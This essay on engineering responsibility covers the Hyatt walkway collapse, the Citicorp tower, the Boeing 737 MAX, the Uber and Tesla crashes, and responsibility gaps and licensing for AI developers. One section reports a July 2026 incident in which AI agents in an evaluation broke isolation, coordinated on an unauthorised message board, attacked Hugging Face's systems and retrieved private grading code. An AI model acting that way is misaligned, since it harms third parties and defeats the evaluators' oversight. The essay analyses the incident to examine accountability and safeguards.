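Three walkways hung across the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, with the second-floor walkway directly below the fourth-floor one. At about 7.05 p.m. on 17 July 1981, a year after the hotel opened, these two fell into the crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186.

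Jack Gillum, president of the engineering firm G.C.E., had put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, who worked under him, was the project engineer. In their design, each walkway rested on hollow steel cross-beams. Six rods hung from the roof, passed through the ends of the fourth-floor beams and continued down to the second-floor beams. At each level, a nut and washer on the rod supported the beam from below.

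The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) reports that each walkway, loaded with the crowd that the building code required designers to assume, put about 20.3 kips (thousands of pounds) on each rod. The nut at the second floor held up that load. The nut at the fourth floor held up the same amount, because the rod itself carried the load from the walkway below. Only the rod above the fourth floor carried both loads.

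The steel fabricator, Havens, asked to replace each long rod with two shorter ones. The first ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the second ran from a point four inches further in on that beam down to the second floor. The lower walkway therefore hung from the upper one, so the nut under the fourth-floor beam had to hold up both walkways.

The same thing happens with two people hanging from a rope. While both grip the rope, each person's hands support only that person's weight. If the lower person lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the rope carries the same load, but the upper person's hands now support both people.

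| Fourth-floor connection (kips) | One long rod, as designed | Two short rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Load the code told designers to assume | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Breaking strength expected under the code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Estimated actual breaking strength | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Actual strength as a share of expected | 60% | 27% |

The connection as originally designed was therefore too weak to meet the code, but the Bureau concluded that it would have held the load on the night of the collapse. As built, the most heavily loaded connection carried about 18.9 kips from the weight of the walkways alone, but its average strength in tests was about 18.2 kips. The people on the walkways added at most another 2.5 kips. Once any one connection failed, the others were too weak to take over its load.

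### How the change got through

The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes several chances to catch the error. Duncan said he had meant Havens to design the connections. But his drawings showed them as finished and left out load figures that had been in his sketches, so Havens assumed Duncan had designed them. When Havens proposed the second set of rods, Duncan told an architect that the change was safe, though he hadn't done the necessary calculations. A technician at G.C.E. asked him about the rods, and he replied that two were "basically the same as the one rod concept". G.C.E.'s procedures called for a detailed check of such connections, but nobody did one before Duncan and Gillum approved Havens's drawings.

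The engineers had another chance to check the walkways when part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid G.C.E. an additional fee to check the design of the whole lobby, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

The state board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld the revocations. The court rejected their defence that structural engineers customarily let fabricators design connections. It held that an engineer could have someone else do that work but could not delegate responsibility for it. Under Missouri's statute, sealing any of the plans made Gillum responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaimed particular documents in writing, and he had not.

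Gillum testified that he had no authority over Havens's employees and so could not accept responsibility for their work. This is a serious objection, because blame requires freedom of action. But Gillum had the relevant control even though he could not tell Havens's staff how to draw a connection. His firm could have refused to approve the drawing, or he could have disclaimed it, but he did not use either option.

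The board disciplined Gillum partly for his own conduct and partly for Duncan's. Disciplining someone for another person's negligence does not fit the four conditions well. The court answered that licensing exists to protect the public, not to punish. On that view, Gillum agreed to answer for Duncan's work when he used his seal, and was paid for doing so, whether or not he deserved moral blame for each of Duncan's mistakes.

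The court also held that the two engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen. They had breached their duty by the time the hotel was built to their design. The court was right to treat a forward-looking duty this way, because the engineers could not control when the connection broke or who was standing beneath it.

### When following the standard is a defence

Duncan's appeal to custom raises the wider question of how far an engineer can rely on accepted practice. Van Gorp concluded from case studies of chemical plant piping, an Amsterdam bridge, a very light car and a composite truck trailer that the answer depends on the type of design. In normal design, Van Gorp and Van de Poel argue, laws and technical standards can give the public good grounds for trusting engineers. Parliaments and recognised standards bodies have approved them through a legitimate process,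 so an engineer who follows them is not imposing a private view of how much safety is enough.

In radical design, engineers have more responsibility because they have to fill the gaps themselves. The trailer team used only the legal limits on weight and height, but it still decided where the heavy, stiff parts would go, and therefore what would hit another road user in a collision. Van Gorp and Van de Poel suggest that trust in such a team might require it to consider perspectives other than its own. *Understanding moral responsibility in the design of trailers* (2005) argues that a moral code often isn't enough to make people see what they are responsible for.

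Normal design is still open to criticism. The Amsterdam bridge engineers made the list of construction risks that the law required, but left the detailed rules on working conditions to the contractor, although their design affected how dangerous the site would be. Radical design may still be the better choice when the existing standards are morally inadequate, as the light car's designers thought the crash tests were.

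The argument also wouldn't have helped Duncan. Van Gorp and Van de Poel exclude informal and company rules from the framework that justifies trust, because no public body has approved them. The custom of leaving connections to fabricators was such a rule, and the connections violated the building code, which did have public approval. Duncan had also never designed a similar system of walkways. A hotel can be an ordinary building and still contain a part that its engineers have little experience with.

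### Citicorp and the duty to disclose

The Citicorp tower in New York, a 59-storey office building completed in 1977, is an example of an unusual structure designed under an ordinary building code. A church occupied one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, stood the tower on tall columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. The city's code required engineers to check wind blowing straight at each face. In 1978, after a student's questions led him to review the design, LeMessurier calculated the effect of wind hitting a corner.

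Wind at 45 degrees pushes on two faces at once, with about 71 per cent of its force in each direction. The two effects cancelled out in some of the tower's diagonal braces but added together in others, where the load was roughly 40 per cent higher than under a wind of the same force blowing straight at one face.

LeMessurier had also learned that the builders had bolted the joints in these braces instead of welding them, a change his firm had approved without telling him. The building's weight squeezed the joints together, so the bolts had to resist only the part of the wind's pull that exceeded the squeeze. Suppose the wind pulls with 100 tonnes and the weight pushes back with 75, leaving 25 for the bolts. If the pull rises by 40 per cent to 140, the bolts have to hold 65, which is 160 per cent more, the same increase LeMessurier gave. He concluded that if a power failure stopped a device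 that damped the tower's swaying, a storm strong enough to bring the tower down could be expected about once in 16 years.

By his account, LeMessurier considered saying nothing. Instead he told the architect, Citicorp and city officials, which put his career at risk. For weeks, welders worked at night attaching steel plates over the bolted joints, while officials drew up secret plans to evacuate the neighbourhood. A hurricane approached in September and turned away. The public heard only that the building was being strengthened and that there was no danger. Joe Morgenstern told the full story in The New Yorker in 1995, and many teachers of engineering ethics have since presented LeMessurier as a model.

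He deserves credit for telling the people who could order repairs, which Duncan and Gillum did not do when they had the chance. The secrecy is harder to defend. Eugene Kremer, an architecture professor, argued in 2002 that the misleading statements denied people in and around the tower the chance to protect themselves. The secrecy also kept other engineers from learning from the mistake for 17 years.

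The risk of panic, the usual defence for not making an announcement, is a reason to plan the announcement carefully. Officials could at least have told tenants to stay away when forecasters expected high winds. An engineer who tells the authorities has fulfilled the most urgent part of the duty to disclose, but still may not help mislead everyone else.

The engineering story has also become less certain. Most accounts credit a student, Diane Hartley, but she did not recall speaking to LeMessurier himself, and another former student later said he had phoned him. Researchers at NIST have since modelled a tower of this shape and found corner winds less severe than LeMessurier had thought, so the repairs may not have been necessary. Even so, his disclosure would not have been a mistake, because he had to act on what he had good reason to believe in 1978, and disclosing it also let other engineers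 check his conclusion.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

LeMessurier could disclose the whole danger because he understood it. At Boeing, different people held different parts of the relevant knowledge.

The engines of the 737 MAX were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to raise the nose in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS responded to the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

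In October 2018 a false sensor reading on a Lion Air flight made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two levels below "catastrophic". Regulators accept a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and their rule that no single fault may cause a failure applies only to catastrophic ones. That rating allowed Boeing to use only one sensor for MCAS.

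The rating depended on what pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. The required reliability of that response follows from the limits. If the failure happens once in 100,000 hours, a crash rate of one in a billion hours is possible only if crews fail to cope with it less than once in 10,000 times:

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

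No evidence supported such confidence. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the sensor failure. In the accidents, that failure also set off other alarms, which competed for the pilots' attention. According to a 2020 US House committee report, one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had found the result catastrophic.

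In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, but kept its hazard rating at "major". Some FAA staff knew about the change, but the FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn did not. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, had asked that group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed. Boeing also stood to lose money if the MAX required simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft in that case. Kroll and colleagues note that pilots did not learn of key differences between MCAS on the MAX and the system on Boeing's military tanker.

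Boeing relied on pilots to contain a failure in a system most of them had never heard of. An engineer rating the hazard could believe that trained pilots would handle it, while someone working on the manual could believe that a function with such a modest hazard rating didn't need explaining.

### Many hands

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) uses the two crashes as an example of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a harm that many people contributed to. A book by Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, defines the problem more strictly, as one that arises when it is reasonable to hold the group responsible but not any individual in it.

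Many people were involved in the Hyatt case too, but Missouri law made one person answerable for all of them. Nobody had to seal the design of MCAS and take on that responsibility. Missouri exempts engineers who work full-time on a manufacturer's products from its licensing rules, and most American states have a similar exemption. For aircraft, the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on the agency's behalf.

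Some people at Boeing still deserved blame. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) consider it "too quick" to conclude that nobody is responsible in cases like this. In 2015 a Boeing engineer emailed to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, so the danger was foreseeable. The people who received that question, or knew about the slow response in the simulator, could have asked for a new hazard rating. After the first crash, ignorance was a much weaker excuse. FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

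The number of people involved makes it harder to tell how much blame each of them deserves. Someone who saw only the rating had less reason to worry than someone who also knew that MCAS had become more powerful. A manager who could have paid for a redesign had more control than either of them.

### Named roles and scapegoats

One remedy is to assign every safety duty to a named role before work begins. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to make responsibilities traceable and to create dedicated senior safety posts. For MCAS, Boeing could have made one engineer responsible for the hazard rating and required them to review it whenever anyone changed the software, the sensors or the pilots' training. When the limit on MCAS's stabiliser movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees in 2016, that engineer would have had to check whether the rating still held.

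The objection to naming one responsible person is that a company could make that person a scapegoat, dismissing the owner of the hazard rating after a crash while the executives who set the budget and schedule kept their jobs. Something like this may have happened to Forkner, the only Boeing employee whom US prosecutors charged over the MAX. They accused him of deceiving the FAA. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing had admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots misled the FAA. That admission placed the fault well below senior management.

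This is a good objection to assigning duties without the means to carry them out, as happened with the outside review of the Florida bridge. A role protects the public only if its holder gets the relevant information, has enough time, and can stop the project. Van de Poel and his co-authors propose involving people in decisions about how to distribute responsibilities, so that they can agree on what is fair. Their reviewer doubts that people with different moral theories will agree. But an engineer and a manager with different moral theories can still agree that three days is too short for a two-week review.

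A named role settles who must answer first, but investigators deciding who is to blame still have to apply the four conditions to everyone else, including the people who chose the budget. Whitbeck takes a distinction between official and moral responsibility from the philosopher John Ladd. A company can transfer an official duty completely from one employee to another, but moral responsibility doesn't transfer in this way. A colleague who notices a dangerous connection still has to speak up, even if checking it is someone else's job.

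A written record can protect the engineer responsible for a design as well as the public. If the engineer asks for a second sensor and a manager refuses, the manager should have to sign the refusal and give a reason.

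## Who is responsible for design decisions in AI

Most of a trained AI model's behaviour comes from training, so nobody decides what the model will do in the way that somebody at Boeing decided that MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. Some philosophers conclude that when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody it is fair to blame, which they call a responsibility gap.

### The responsibility gap

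The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre. His argument has six steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. The user answers for a machine that behaves as the manual describes, and the maker for one that doesn't.
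3. A learning machine changes its own rules while people use it, in response to situations its maker never saw.
4. If the machine uses a neural network, the maker can't read what it has learned and can only test it from outside.
5. Users often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has more information than they do.
6. So neither maker nor user has enough control to be responsible. Society must give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face the gap.

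One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that the system will reduce average waiting times, but could not have predicted this wait. The system learns by trial and error, so making some errors is part of how it works.

The third step fits many current AI models less well than it fits the lifts. A developer usually finishes training a language model before releasing it, and can test the version that customers will use, though nobody can test every request or combination of tools. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to AI agents on the grounds that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But complete control is a very high standard. We blame an owner who lets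 a dangerous dog off the lead, even though owners don't have complete control over their dogs.

### Answering for the decision to release

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, reject the idea that losing control removes responsibility. They imagine a person with epilepsy who has a seizure while driving and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer during the seizure, but had chosen to drive knowing that one might happen. In their view, people who use an autonomous weapon or a self-driving car are also responsible for the kinds of accident they know it may cause. They consider the user the most obvious person to blame. The argument applies at least as well to developers, who usually know more about the system and decide when to release it.

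Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats that as a separate point, though it may be the one that matters most to a victim.

A developer who freely chooses to release a system easily meets two of the four conditions for blame: causal contribution and freedom of action. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how precisely we describe it. The lift maker could foresee that somebody would sometimes wait too long, but not that this particular executive would. Matthias replies that a statistic is not a guarantee against errors, and so cannot settle who is responsible. Yet engineers take responsibility for a statistical risk whenever they design to a target probability of failure. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a responsibility gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen even the kind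 of harm that occurred.

Their list omits the remaining condition, wrongdoing, which causes more difficulty. If doctors have cleared a driver after years without a seizure, and the driver then has one and crashes, most people would call it bad luck. Taking a known risk is wrong only if it breaks some norm about how large the risk may be or what precautions it requires. Many countries have such rules for drivers with epilepsy, but AI companies have mostly written their own rules for releasing models.

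The reply therefore refutes the claim that unpredictability excuses developers, but it leaves a smaller gap in responsibility where nobody has settled how much risk is too much. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the gap can't be closed "fatalists" and those who think existing institutions can cope "deflationists". Neither view seems quite right, because institutions could close most of the gap, but many of those needed for AI don't exist yet.

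Ordinary people don't seem to excuse developers for harm involving AI. In experiments described in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still held developers causally responsible when the AI played a leading part in the harm. They judged a developer who had ignored test results for profit much like one who had never run the tests. This fits the principle that people are responsible for what they could reasonably have found out, but it doesn't prove that the developers deserved blame.

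### When a machine replaces an employee

A victim needs compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, consider both problems. Most of them worked at the University of York, in computer science, law and philosophy, and they describe three gaps:

- **Semantic gap:** designers can't fully specify what they want the system to do.
- **Responsibility gap:** nobody has enough control and knowledge to deserve blame for what it does.
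- **Liability gap:** the victim bears the loss because nobody has to pay.

They trace all three to the same causes: unpredictable surroundings, a complex system, and people handing decisions over to it. For example, a self-driving car may need to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. If its designers never decided when it should do so, they can't foresee what it will do, and an injured person will struggle to prove that it did the wrong thing.

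The liability gap is easiest to see when a machine takes over someone's job. Suppose a shop's courier carelessly knocks down a pedestrian. Under English law the shop has to pay, even if it chose and trained the courier well, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work. If the shop replaces the courier with a delivery robot and the robot knocks down a pedestrian in the same way, the shop can't be liable on the robot's behalf, because a robot is not a legal person and can't commit a legal wrong. The pedestrian has to show that the shop itself was careless, which is difficult if the shop followed the manufacturer's instructions.

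Suing the manufacturer may not help. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't require proof of fault, but the pedestrian must prove that the robot was defective. The manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after the sale, as learned behaviour might, or if scientific knowledge at the time would not have revealed it. The shop can therefore reduce its legal exposure by replacing a careful courier with a more dangerous robot.

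Burton and colleagues propose making a shop liable for its robot as if the robot were an employee, without giving robots any other legal status. Businesses would then have a legal incentive to choose the safer option, whether human or machine. For automated vehicles, the UK Parliament had already closed much of the liability gap in 2018 by making insurers liable.

To narrow the responsibility gap, Burton and colleagues want engineers, legal experts and people who know the setting to work through difficult cases during design. The group would deliberate much as van de Poel recommends for choosing between moral theories. Designers would then know more about what they were asking the system to do, and have more control over it. Burton and colleagues also want the safety case to state how responsibility is divided between designer, operator and user, and they want developers to check the safety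 case against what happens in service.

According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. The new rules cover products released from 9 December 2026 and make it easier for victims to get compensation. But a company can owe compensation without having done anything wrong, so designers can't work out from liability alone what to do differently.

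Without a clear rule on who is responsible, victims may end up paying. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment in which mock jurors divided the fault for an accident, then divided it again without the AI as an option. Jurors who had blamed the AI had to move its share to someone else. If a juror moves 15 per cent of the fault from the AI to a victim with a £100,000 claim, the victim loses £15,000.

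### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 mph, and could have stopped in about 40 metres even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. But the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path, so it failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car.

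Uber had also removed or weakened several protections that might have made up for this mistake:

- **Volvo's own systems:** Uber deactivated the car's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Streetsblog USA reports Uber's explanation that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver, and that Uber could not at the time build its own system on top of Volvo's braking.
- **A one-second delay:** When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. At 44 mph the delay used up about 20 metres, and the operator got no alert when it began.
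- **No hard braking in a lost cause:** If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make the impact less severe.
- **One operator:** Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

Vasquez was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

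Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. But delaying the braking made the operator the main protection in an emergency. People pay less attention to a machine when they seldom have to intervene, and the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk. Boeing made a similar mistake when it relied on pilots to contain an MCAS failure.

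The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign blame.

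Prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez, whom they accused of negligent homicide. In March 2019 a county attorney had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, as Fortune reported. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

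Vasquez meets the conditions for blame, but some people at Uber probably do too. Matthias's gap hardly arises here, because people had written the one-second delay into the system and had chosen to use one operator. The problem of many hands is harder, because different people made the decisions and no single decision made the crash certain. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep track of an object's past movement and made Volvo's emergency braking available again. These changes suggest that the incompatibility was a problem engineers could solve, though they don't prove that Uber could easily have made them before the crash.

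The NTSB also wanted someone to examine such choices before testing began. It asked the regulator to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads, according to a letter from NHTSA (2020).

### Benavides v. Tesla

Prosecutors in the Uber case had to decide whom to charge, whereas a civil jury can divide fault among several parties. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

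Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found him mostly to blame and Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Tesla's share of about $129 million in compensation was roughly $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

The plaintiffs said the car should have had three features it lacked: a block on using Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), four business groups reply that none of these was standard in 2019, and that McGee was overriding Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. They argue that braking for hazards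 outside the lane could make cars stop for no reason, and they fear that companies will stop offering new safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others.

That fear is reasonable for a feature that only adds protection, but less so for Autopilot, which can also encourage drivers to stop watching the road. Limiting where drivers could use it, or checking that they were watching, would have controlled a danger that came with Tesla's own product. What was standard in 2019 does matter, though, because Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the company made it.

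In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July to reverse the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce punitive damages to about $129 million.

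Electrek also reports that the judge had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A company that controls the record of what its machine did can strongly influence whether anyone can hold it responsible.

### The July 2026 break-in

Vasquez and McGee were each behind the wheel and could have looked up and braked. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody was supervising each agent the way a driver supervises a car.

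METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". By its account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents also built on other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

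Running so many agents at once made isolation especially important. Suppose each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one of 1,200 would find it is

1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰ = 11%

When one agent escapes, the others can use the gap it found unless the agents really are isolated from one another. If they can communicate, that gap becomes a common cause of failure for all of them. A developer therefore has to check the barriers between agents as carefully as the barrier around them, and decide who monitors the agents and who can stop them all. The fact that 700 agents had time to join the attack suggests that OpenAI's monitoring was too slow, or that nobody acted on it quickly enough.

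California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). No court has ruled on that allegation.

A company runs a cybersecurity evaluation to find out whether its models can break into computers, so it has to plan for the possibility that they can. OpenAI might answer that nobody could have predicted hundreds of agents cooperating through a message board, but if the harm is described more broadly, as models breaking into computers, foreseeability looks like the easier part of California's case. Showing which safeguards a reasonable developer would have used may be harder, because the industry has no agreed standard for isolating agents. OpenAI's position is even weaker morally than legally, because Hugging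 Face had not agreed to bear any of the risk of the test and had no say in the precautions.

### Should AI developers need a licence?

An engineer who designs a hotel works under rules that have no counterpart for the developer of an AI model.

| | Structural engineer of a hotel | Developer of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| **Permission to practise** | A state licence, which a board can revoke | None required |
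| **Who answers for the design** | The engineer of record, who seals the plans | Whoever the company chooses, if anyone |
| **Standard of practice** | The building code and accepted practice | Company policies and general frameworks |

Governments and standards bodies have published guidance on managing AI risk, and the EU has passed the AI Act. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, say these raise expectations about monitoring and human oversight but "are not engineering standards per se". A developer can follow them and still not know how strong the isolation around an agent must be.

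A standard would help most with the condition of wrongdoing. Missouri's licensing board could discipline Duncan and Gillum over the Hyatt walkways without first deciding how strong a connection should be, because the building code had already settled that. Careful developers would benefit too, since they could cite the standard when something went wrong despite their precautions. A seal would give one person a reason to check the work and the power to refuse it. A licence would also make the sanction personal, because an engineer who loses one can't simply do the same work for another firm.

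A standard can work even when AI produces the design. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) had an AI system design a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine. It used 8.1 per cent less steel than a design by human engineers. The China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, approved the concept after three rounds of questions about matters such as stability, fatigue and mooring. Its reviewers could check the foundation against written rules, so they did not have to predict what the AI would do next. When the product is the AI model itself, reviewers have no comparable rules.

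That is also the main argument against licensing. An examination has to test settled knowledge, and much of what a developer needs to know about controlling AI agents is unsettled or only a few months old. A seal on a whole model would require someone to vouch for behaviour that nobody can yet verify, and that person could easily become a scapegoat. Licensing could also shut out small companies and university researchers, while large companies could absorb the cost. And traditional engineering relies on licences less than the comparison suggests. Most American states exempt engineers who work on a manufacturer's products, and airliners are safe largely because a regulator approves the aircraft.

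These are good reasons not to license everyone who trains a model, but they don't rule out a seal for narrower jobs. A named engineer could certify that a test environment is isolated, after other people had tried to break out of it. An engineer could also certify an agent's permissions, which an outsider can check against a written list. Both jobs are closer to ordinary computer security than to predicting how a model will behave. A seal might not have prevented the July break-in, but it would have given someone the job of looking for the gap and the authority to delay the test.

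### The duty to speak up

Engineers' codes of ethics generally put public safety above an employer's secrets. An AI researcher who finds a danger has no licensing board to appeal to and may depend entirely on the employer.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some of these researchers legal protection. Companies that develop the most advanced models may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and can make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports.

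The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An incident on the scale of the Hyatt collapse would exceed that threshold, but one on the scale of the Tempe crash would not.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the reason given was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and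 that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has good reason to protect some information, such as weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and researchers can break a fair rule with good motives. But METR can judge a company's safety only if employees tell it things the company might prefer to keep private. If employees think talking to METR could get them fired, they will say less, and METR may not know what they left out.

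SB 53 does not include outside evaluators among the people to whom employees can safely report, so it doesn't settle what staff may disclose to them. Companies and evaluators could settle much of this themselves by agreeing in writing, before each review, what staff may disclose. They could also name someone outside the company to decide disputed cases before anyone is dismissed.
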